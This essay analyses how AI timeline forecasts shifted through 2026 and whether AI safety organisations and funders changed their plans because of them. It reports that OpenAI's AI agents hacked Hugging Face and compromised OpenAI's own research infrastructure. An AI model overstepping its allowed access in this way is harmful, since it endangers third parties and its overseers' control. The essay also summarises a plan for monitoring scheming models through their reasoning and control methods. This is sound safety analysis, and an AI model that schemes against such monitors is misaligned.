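All these dates are for a 50% success rate. METR's Megan Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that longer tasks usually need higher reliability to be useful. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about 1.2 hours, which is 7.1 doublings from a month. If each doubling takes 131 days, AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability in the second half of 2028, more than a year later than at 50%.

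### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to do before it transforms the world, or even before it replaces programmers. The AI Futures Project had to guess, so its dates depend on that guess as well as on the trend in task length.

One of the group's milestones is an Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's April 2025 forecast was for a "superhuman coder", which is similar to an Automated Coder but somewhat stronger.

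| Forecast | Milestone | Whose median | Date | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 | Starting point: a forecasting model that gave December 2028, plus time for whatever it had left out |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | late 2029 | A rebuilt forecasting model, and progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| | | Lifland | early 2032 | |
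| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | Faster growth of METR's horizons, and a lower guess at the horizon needed |
| | | Lifland | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | The group | slightly earlier than in April | Two new methods, which gave similar dates |
| | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

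Two series in the table can be compared. The medians for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier between December and April, then only slightly in August. Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved at least a year earlier between August and November.

It is harder to say how much later the forecast dates became during 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario, a detailed story of one way things might go. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, AI that speeds up AI research passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Many readers took the title as a forecast, so the December update looked to them like a retreat of several years. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report, the team had given 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous programming,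 and some members expected it later. Kokotajlo explained that the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario was published, and had since moved "a little" later because events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story.

#### What changed in April 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the numbers behind the change. Kokotajlo now thought that METR's horizon was doubling every four months, rather than every 5.5. After seeing how good Opus 4.6 was, he also lowered the 80% horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

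A year of work is about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours takes about 10.7 doublings, and reaching three years of work takes 12.3. With Kokotajlo's old numbers, a steady trend would reach the milestone about 68 months after February 2026. Lowering the requirement from three years to one would shorten that to 59 months, and adding the faster doubling time would shorten it to 43. The faster doubling time therefore accounts for roughly 16 of the 25 months saved, and Kokotajlo's judgement about how long the tasks need to be accounts for the other nine.

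But 43 months after February 2026 is the autumn of 2029, and his median was mid-2028. The rest of the difference depends on assuming that the doublings will get faster. The forecasters knew that people disagreed strongly about how much faster, and that METR's measurements couldn't settle the question. A critical reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, likewise found that the data don't show which kind of growth curve is right.

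#### What changed in August 2026

These weaknesses led the AI Futures Project to look for measures that didn't need a target horizon. In August it added AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work when they use AI. It gave uplift the most weight.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and he expected the gain over unaided work to double every five months. He expected an Automated Coder to correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, so the gain had to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

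Forecasts based on task length, uplift and revenue all gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for each method himself, and the group admitted that its members might have been biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing beliefs. From August onwards, the forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would make the real dates later.

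### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The next change came within three months and drew on evidence about how AI research itself was going. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

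METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to extracts by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

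METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely did research on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change.

The estimate doesn't rest on employees' reports of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. For example, imagine that half the time needed to develop a new model goes to work that AI makes 12 times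 faster, and the other half to training runs that AI doesn't speed up. Development would then take 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the old time, so it would be only about 1.85 times as fast.

The twofold estimate may be too high. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like a speed-up. Epoch AI found that progress across all companies had already become much faster in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. This gives some reason to doubt that progress was unusually slow, but Anthropic may not have followed the industry's pattern.

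Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump in the spring and no lasting change in the rate.

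### Why the forecasters had given it less than 4%

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. One way to get this number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. In August, they had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even in their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs.

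The invented example helps show why. In August, Kokotajlo thought AI made programmers about twice as fast. If AI doubles the speed of work that takes up only half the development time, development as a whole is about 1.33 times as fast. For development to be 1.7 times as fast, that work would have to go nearly six times as fast. The group's actual model is far more complicated, but it also treats human and AI labour as only one of the things progress depends on. The forecasters considered several explanations for their mistake, including wrong inputs and a wrong structure, but didn't reach a firm conclusion.

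Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates the group had used, also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa had published a simpler forecasting model in METR's *Notes*, in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Zvi thought people should have seen the speed-up coming, because Anthropic had already estimated it to be at least 1.5 times in the documentation for a model it released six weeks earlier.

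To turn the surprise into new dates, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their forecasting model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This method is fragile when fewer than one run in 25 matches, because the matching runs all have unusual settings, which also affect what happens later in the run. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later.

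Simpler extrapolations gave less extreme dates. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. The final forecast, which weighed all of these, was 2027. The estimated chance of AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028 was between 35% and 65%.

How much a reader should follow them depends mostly on where the true overall speed-up falls in METR's range. If it is 1.3 and AI is responsible for 80% of it, AI's part is about 1.23 (1.3^0.8), which is within Greenblatt's original range. If it is 3, with the same share, AI's part is about 2.4. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

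METR's work led to both of the big forecast revisions in 2026, through the time horizons in April and the Anthropic report in November. If a research group shortens its schedule because METR reports faster progress, and then again because the AI Futures Project has changed its forecast, it is counting much of the same evidence twice. The forecasters' uncertainty is also much larger than any of their revisions. In the forecast that Ord cites, Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050.

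### Reliability and cost

Toby Ord objects to using the horizon trend to predict when transformative AI will arrive. He argues that nobody knows how long the horizons are at the reliability that serious work demands, and that the cost of each task may be rising along with its length.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 99% horizon can't be reliably calculated from the fitted curve either, because curves with the same 50% horizon can have very different 99% horizons. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. Ord has suggested a simpler rule, in which an AI is equally likely to fail in each further minute of a task, so its success rate halves every 12 hours. Under that rule the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes, thirty times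 as long. It isn't clear from METR's data which is more accurate. In METR's tests, a more flexible version of Ord's rule predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as METR's own formula did.

METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If so, starting from a shorter horizon delays the forecasts by a fixed amount. At 131 days per doubling, AI would complete one-month tasks with 99% reliability in 2029 if it started from 10 minutes, and in 2031 if it started from 20 seconds. The critical reanalysis finds that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, but it also treats this as a fixed delay. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, which moves the forecasts by only about a year.

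A slower growth rate would matter more, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons do grow more slowly on real work. He compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on AI's performance inside their own companies, where tasks are messier and horizons much shorter. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. But Naam's complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy fits METR's own finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass a benchmark's automatic tests.

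Companies may reach longer horizons partly by letting their models use much more computing power on each task. AI could then do a month's work long before it could do it more cheaply than a person, and the economic effects would come later than the horizon suggests.

METR has started to measure this with an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement for the same money. AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already excellent entry. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. Only GPT-5.5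 and Opus 4.8 made real progress, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

These results seem hard to reconcile with a doubling of the pace at Anthropic a few months later. But the AI models in the contest worked alone, while those at Anthropic mostly helped people who could choose the problems and throw out the bad ideas. Anthropic's staff also used newer models that the public didn't have.

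## Which safety organisations changed the timing of their work, and were forecasts the reason?

While these forecasts were changing, several safety organisations dropped slow projects, set themselves deadlines or began spending money much faster. Most said this was partly because advanced AI might arrive soon, but they usually cited their own leaders' expectations rather than a published forecast. Nearly all also gave other reasons, such as new interest from politicians or a research programme that wasn't working.

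### MIRI gives up on slow research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who might work on existential risks. It turned to mathematical theory in 2013 and to a search for new foundations for AI in 2017. Ord recommended roughly this order in 2014, with growth first and specific research later, but MIRI had started much sooner.

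MIRI's 2017 project was a long-term attempt to find a way to build AI that people could understand and steer, without relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which companies train nearly all modern AI. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI gave up partly because progress was slow. Soares thought that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that a group progressing too slowly should switch to something that could still affect the first AGI systems.

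MIRI gave up its main project before it had a new plan. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old research, and others looked for new ideas. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, so its planned spending changed little.

The search lasted about two years. In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the organisation had changed course during 2023 and would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments wouldn't agree to that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

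MIRI tried to gain more time rather than switch to quicker research. It kept some alignment research but doubted that the work would succeed unless policy delayed AI.

According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, the institute made the change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful about agreements between governments. A shorter forecast was only part of the reason for its pessimism. MIRI's staff had expected AGI soon before GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although those models made some of them more worried.

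In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. That would still have given the ten researchers' eight-year theory a slightly better than even chance of being ready in time. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic mainly because they thought the field had made little progress on the hard parts of the problem. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting the problem.

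One MIRI staff member agreed that time was short but disagreed with the plan in a footnote to the announcement. They thought MIRI was better at research than at politics, and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards, for at least the next year or two. They also thought substantial regulation was unlikely within one to three years, so they expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies.

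MIRI's change of course was slow. In December 2024, a member of its communications team told the forum user Roko that the work of making the shift was a large part of why MIRI had seemed quiet that year. It had set up a communications team and a technical governance team, and did much less alignment research than before. By then it had reserves for about two years, according to a summary of the year-end update from MIRI (2024).

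### OpenAI sets a four-year deadline

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The company believed superintelligence could arrive "this decade". Jan Leike, who co-led the team, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

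The team planned to first build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and check that this AI was aligned. It would then run the AI on vast amounts of computing power to do the rest of the work. The schedule therefore put much of the work near the end, when AI could do it.

OpenAI was unsure how fast AI would develop over the next few years, so it planned for superintelligence, the harder target, rather than AGI. It also thought the problem had become easier to work on because early experiments looked promising, there were better ways to measure progress, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models.

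OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be used over four years. Because the amount was fixed, it would equal only 2% of OpenAI's total if that total grew tenfold by the end of the period. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got what it was promised. The team broke up in May 2024, three years before its deadline.

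OpenAI's next dates were for AI research in general. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. By its own measurements, its AI could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

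An automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, which OpenAI gives as one reason to build it. OpenAI's 2023 plan similarly relied on an automated alignment researcher, which had to exist well before mid-2027 to solve alignment by then. OpenAI now expects an automated researcher in March 2028, nine months after that deadline, though the two systems may not be the same. It no longer gives a date for solving alignment, and it admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement.

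OpenAI also changed the timing of its safety work in the summer of 2026, this time because of an accident. Its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in July OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. For about two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release while it tightened security and monitoring. It now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so safety staff have to start work on each model sooner, regardless of forecasts for 2028.

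### A plan for AGI by 2027

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of them. In January 2025 its co-founder and chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published *What's the short timeline plan?*, a plan for what AI companies should do if they had only two or three years left. He wrote it in a personal capacity, so it doesn't show that Apollo changed its work.

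Hobbhahn imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow the plan, but refuses to delay by more than three months. He assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment before then, so researchers would have to use better versions of the tools they already had. At a minimum, they had to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by the time AI could replace a top researcher, and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research wasn't scheming successfully.

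Hobbhahn's first priorities followed from these. He thought companies should keep the reasoning that models write down readable and honest, and monitor it automatically. They should also develop control methods that work even if the reasoning becomes unreadable, study how scheming begins, build better tests and improve security. He put interpretability and other fundamental research in a second layer. He wanted that research to continue, but thought that working out the fundamentals first was "too risky of a bet" on such a short timeline.

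Some work with a long lead time became a higher priority, however. The strongest security measures may take several years to develop, so a company that waits until it needs them will be too late. Hobbhahn also suggested, with less confidence, that instead of doing experiments themselves, researchers might write a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later.

His median forecast for AI that could replace a top researcher was 2027. But he argued that a plan was needed even if the chance of such dates was only somewhat above 10%, so readers could accept the plan without accepting his forecast.

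A reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan also assumed governments wouldn't act in time. If they might, briefing senior officials, preparing for emergencies and designing ways to verify an international agreement should be among its top priorities. MIRI had chosen similar priorities a year earlier.

### 80,000 Hours stops covering everything

80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good. It had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but also produced advice on pandemics, nuclear war and other subjects. On 20 March 2025, it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that its new work would aim to make the arrival of AGI go well.

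In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours said AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also said that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms were settled, and that it was well placed to help them.

The change affected some of 80,000 Hours' programmes more than others. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, and jobs in other fields could stay on the job board because listing them took little work. New articles on other subjects nearly stopped, because each one took time that writers could spend on AI. About 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI, according to a reader's post, *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*. The organisation also planned to recruit more actively for important jobs and to publish a nearly finished career guide.

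80,000 Hours cut back on building the effective altruism community and turned to filling jobs in AI. This moved it in the direction that Ord's 2014 plan had set out for career advice.

One reader objected that newer groups would find it very hard, in the short term, to replace an advice service that covered many causes and had built up trust over thirteen years of development. Another, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its old focus if short timelines proved wrong, for instance if AI failed to reach some benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, but its announcement included no such test and said the threshold for changing the overall approach would be reasonably high.

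### A new forecast at the largest funder

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety outside the AI companies, and it employed one of the best-known forecasters, Ajeya Cotra. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She changed her forecast mainly because she had adopted a lower threshold for transformative AI. She now thought that AI which automated most AI research would be enough to transform the world soon afterwards.

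Cotra wasn't sure that such a large change in forecast mattered for any decision, though one would expect it to affect Open Philanthropy's plans if forecasts drive schedules. In theory, the funder should move money from other risks to AI, but it already wanted to spend more on AI than it could because it had too few people to find and assess grants. Cotra had also already steered her career in a direction that suited shorter timelines.

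She expected the biggest effect to be that she would talk more forcefully about urgency when trying to recruit people. She was also considering whether fairly limited AI systems might make very fast progress on alignment in the last months or year before AI became able to take over the world. OpenAI based its 2023 schedule on a similar hope.

Four years later the same funder was changing its schedule a great deal. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures for its commitments:

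| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It simplified approvals, so a typical grant now needs the active agreement of just one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation about the idea, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

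The head of this grantmaking gave two reasons for going faster. The first was that many experts, and the head personally, now thought transformative AI might arrive sooner, perhaps within a few years. The second was that new donors might give a lot of money, which organisations could use well only if they had already started to grow. Hiring and planning take time, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

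Shorter timelines also changed how Coefficient Giving looked for projects. A staff member wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that "as our AI timelines shorten", the funder had put more effort into identifying missing projects and finding people to start them. It had closed an open call for proposals to free staff time for this. Starting a project takes much more work per dollar than assessing an application, but many of the gaps had drawn no good applications.

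The shortage of grantmakers that Cotra described in 2022 had therefore not gone away. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would often wait another year. One reader doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. A staff member replied that some groups wanted other donors, some could spend more but not well enough to beat the alternatives, and some were waiting to be assessed. The wait for assessment still reflects a shortage of staff, though the reader's objection suggests that simpler grants could have moved some of the money sooner.

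### The slower work that Coefficient Giving kept

In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The organisation's other AI teams are organised by subject and spread their grants across possible arrival dates.

Coefficient Giving's stated reason is uncertainty. The head of the grantmaking was unsure of the short forecasts and thought most of the funder's work would also be worth doing if timelines were long. The funder also wants to leave room for neglected work that takes a long time.

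The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead "rigorous alignment research". The funder recently recommended less than half as much, just over $70 million for two years, for Redwood Research, which is known for its work on AI control. Epoch AI's renewal is $68 million for three years. The size of the Resolution grant doesn't prove that Irving's research has a long lead time, since a large budget for staff and computing may be meant to shorten it. Tsimerman's institute is a clearer example of research with a long lead time, because mathematicians new to the subject need time to learn it before they can contribute much.

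Even MIRI and Hobbhahn, who expected very short timelines, kept some slower research in their plans. They gave it lower priority but did not argue that everyone should stop doing it.

### More money, and few people to give it away

Other funders are growing as well. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the middle of 2026, lists what each gave in 2025, what it will probably give in 2026 and how many full-time staff work on its AI safety grants:

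| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grantmaking staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million | 6 |
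| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion | 107 |

If these estimates are right, funding from the nine groups will more than triple in a year. Their staff would have to give away an average of about $17 million each, and the two at the OpenAI Foundation would have to give away $125 million each.

The totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another, and Longview's 2026 figure is double its figure for the first six months. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the funder's own $351 million, probably because the two figures cover different sets of grants. The totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

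Funding can grow much faster than the number of experienced researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to spend more on computing power and salaries, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Tripling funding will therefore probably produce less than three times as much research at first.

### Did the plans follow the published forecasts?

If published forecasts caused these changes, they should have moved first. Mostly they didn't:

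| Change of plan | Published forecasts at the time |
|---|---|
| MIRI drops its 2017 project, December 2020 | Metaculus still gave 2047 for general AI ten months later |
| OpenAI sets its four-year deadline, July 2023 | Metaculus had given 2040 the previous autumn, and AI researchers 2059 in their latest survey |
| MIRI turns to policy, during 2023 | Much the same as for OpenAI |
| Hobbhahn proposes his plan, January 2025 | METR hadn't yet published its first time horizons, nor the AI Futures Project its *AI 2027* scenario |
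| 80,000 Hours changes focus, March 2025 | METR published its first time horizons that month, and *AI 2027* came out in April |
| Coefficient Giving reports closing its open call, May 2026 | The AI Futures Project had shortened its forecasts in April |

MIRI and OpenAI acted as if AI might arrive long before the crowd or the surveyed researchers expected, so their own expectations must have mattered more than either group's median forecast. Hobbhahn relied on published views, including forecasts that Kokotajlo had been making for years, but he also cited the speed of recent progress, AI companies' stated plans, and two new reasoning models from OpenAI.

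Coefficient Giving may not have followed the forecasts, although it looks like the best example of a funder that did. The head of its grantmaking attributed the change in personal expectations largely to rapid progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and daily use of AI. The AI Futures Project uses some of the same evidence, so the funder and the forecasters could have changed their views independently. Coefficient Giving also doubled its AI grants in 2025, before the forecasts shortened in April 2026.

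Plans can also influence forecasts. Cotra suspected that many of her friends held short timelines partly because these justified their decision to devote their careers to AI risk. Her own choices since 2020 also looked better under her new forecast than under her old one. People often told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most people outside her circle would have said the opposite. Staff at an organisation already committed to urgent work may likewise find evidence for short timelines more convincing.

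Expectations about when AGI would arrive still mattered. Soares gave up on slow research partly because of when he expected AGI, Hobbhahn ranked research by whether it could help within two or three years, and Coefficient Giving explicitly linked its search for new projects to shorter timelines. There is good evidence that beliefs about timelines affected these choices, but much less that the well-known forecasts changed those beliefs.

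### When the forecasts moved later

In late 2025, some leading forecasters expected AI to take longer than they had previously thought, which allows a different test of whether forecasts change work schedules. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that AI would need about four more years to do one-month tasks with 80% reliability if the length of tasks it could do kept doubling every 170 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also pushed back their dates for automated coding by the time of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*.

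None of the organisations described here announced a slower schedule when forecasts lengthened. 80,000 Hours comes closest to a direct test, because it changed its forecast on the same page that announced its new focus. In January 2026 it replaced a reference to AGI by 2030 with AGI "within the next decade", but kept the same plan. A note explained that the organisation now considered arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030.

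80,000 Hours still considered AGI by 2030 plausible, and evidently didn't need it to be the most likely outcome. Its belief that people should influence AI before laws and norms were settled didn't depend on a precise year. Hobbhahn's argument doesn't require early arrival to be the most likely outcome either, since a 10% chance is enough to justify a plan for it. An organisation that reasons this way can move its median forecast by several years without changing its work.

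Another, less flattering explanation is that organisations may readily change their plans when forecasts shorten but ignore forecasts that lengthen. 80,000 Hours had already given up much of its work on other causes and set a high threshold for changing direction again, so going back would have been difficult and embarrassing.

The episode was too short to show which explanation is right. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and earlier again in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher who had expected AI progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025 now expected it to be faster. MIRI had needed much of a year to carry out its change of strategy. A group that began a similar change in December to suit the later dates would still have been reorganising in April, when the dates moved earlier again.

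### What else could have changed the plans?

New political opportunities explain MIRI's move into policy at least as well as shorter timelines do. MIRI had already judged its main research too slow in 2020, but it spent the next two years looking for better technical plans. It turned to policy only after the public had begun to take the danger seriously. The response to an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* pleasantly surprised MIRI, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and the Senate leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking Bourgon and the other guests for their probability of doom. Without this change in attitudes, MIRI might well have kept looking for technical plans. 80,000 Hours also mentioned the chance to influence AGI before the rules were set, so political opportunities probably affected its decision too.

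Capable systems gave researchers something to study, as OpenAI said in 2023. Several of Hobbhahn's priorities would have made little sense a few years earlier, when models didn't write out long chains of reasoning that researchers could monitor. Some of the move towards near-term work would therefore have happened even if nobody had changed their timelines. But the influence of better models can't be fully separated from that of forecasts, because the same models that made experiments possible also led people to think AGI was closer. It also doesn't explain MIRI's decision well, since MIRI responded to GPT-4 by putting less emphasis on research.

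The loss of money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, explains less. A shortage of money after FTX collapsed in November 2022 might have forced groups to drop slow projects, but OpenAI had its own money, and the sharpest change in grantmaking since then has been a rise. The collapse may have delayed decisions at 80,000 Hours. According to its own later review, the organisation had interim leaders for a long time after the collapse and appointed a permanent chief executive only in January 2024. It announced its focus on AGI 14 months later. Having a permanent leader may have made it easier to act on beliefs that many staff already held.

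New money is a strong alternative explanation for Coefficient Giving's growth. Its biosecurity grants had risen at least fivefold since 2024, compared with about sixfold for AI safety. Shorter AI timelines might account for some of the biosecurity increase, because advanced AI could make it easier to create biological weapons. But Coefficient Giving is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals, where the date of transformative AI matters much less, and it attributes the growth across all its causes to the wave of donations it expects. Shorter timelines better explain why it created a team focused on the early arrival of transformative AI and why it closed an open call so that it could start projects itself.

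## How does the best schedule change when AI is expected sooner?

The organisations that changed their plans relied mostly on judgement, but a few researchers have tried to calculate how fast a funder should spend its money on AI safety, given a timeline distribution. For AI seven to ten years away, their answers range from 5% to 35% of the funder's savings a year, and a small number of assumptions account for most of that range.

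### A budget in two parts

Suppose a group spends a share x of its research budget in an early period and saves the rest. Each dollar it saves will buy g times as much useful research later, because savings earn interest and researchers will understand the problem better. But with probability p, AI arrives at the end of the early period, before the group can use its savings. The group completes x units of research if that happens and x + g(1 − x) units otherwise.

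More research is better, but the second million hours add less than the first. Cotton-Barratt argues that if people don't know how hard a problem is, even to within several orders of magnitude, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work they do. Each doubling of the work then adds the same amount to the chance of success. The group should therefore maximise:

p·ln(x) + (1 − p)·ln(x + g(1 − x))

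At the best x, spending slightly more early gains as much if AI comes early as it loses if AI comes late:

p / x = (1 − p)(g − 1) / (x + g(1 − x))

Solving this gives x = p·g / (g − 1), or the whole budget if the result is more than 1. If g is 1.5, the early share is three times the probability of early arrival:

| Chance that AI arrives early | Share to spend early |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% |
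| One third or more | everything |

If the chance that AI arrives in the early period rises from 10% to 20%, the group should spend twice as much early, even though the median arrival date stays in the late period. The two invented forecasts also lead to different early spending, although both have a median of ten years. If the early period is the first three years, the front-loaded forecast gives a 23% chance that AI arrives in that period, so the group should spend 69% of its budget early. The back-loaded forecast gives a 3% chance, so the group should spend 9% early.

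A higher g favours saving. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the early share is 40% if g is 2 and about 22% if g is 10, but it never falls below 20%. That floor comes partly from the logarithm, which makes arrival with no research infinitely bad. A field that already has some research can delay more of its spending. If its existing research equals a fifth of what the whole budget would buy today, and g is 1.5, the early share is 16% for a 10% chance of early arrival and 52% for a 20% chance. Both shares are lower than they would be with no existing research, but doubling the chance now more than triples the share.

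### Which arrival date to prepare for

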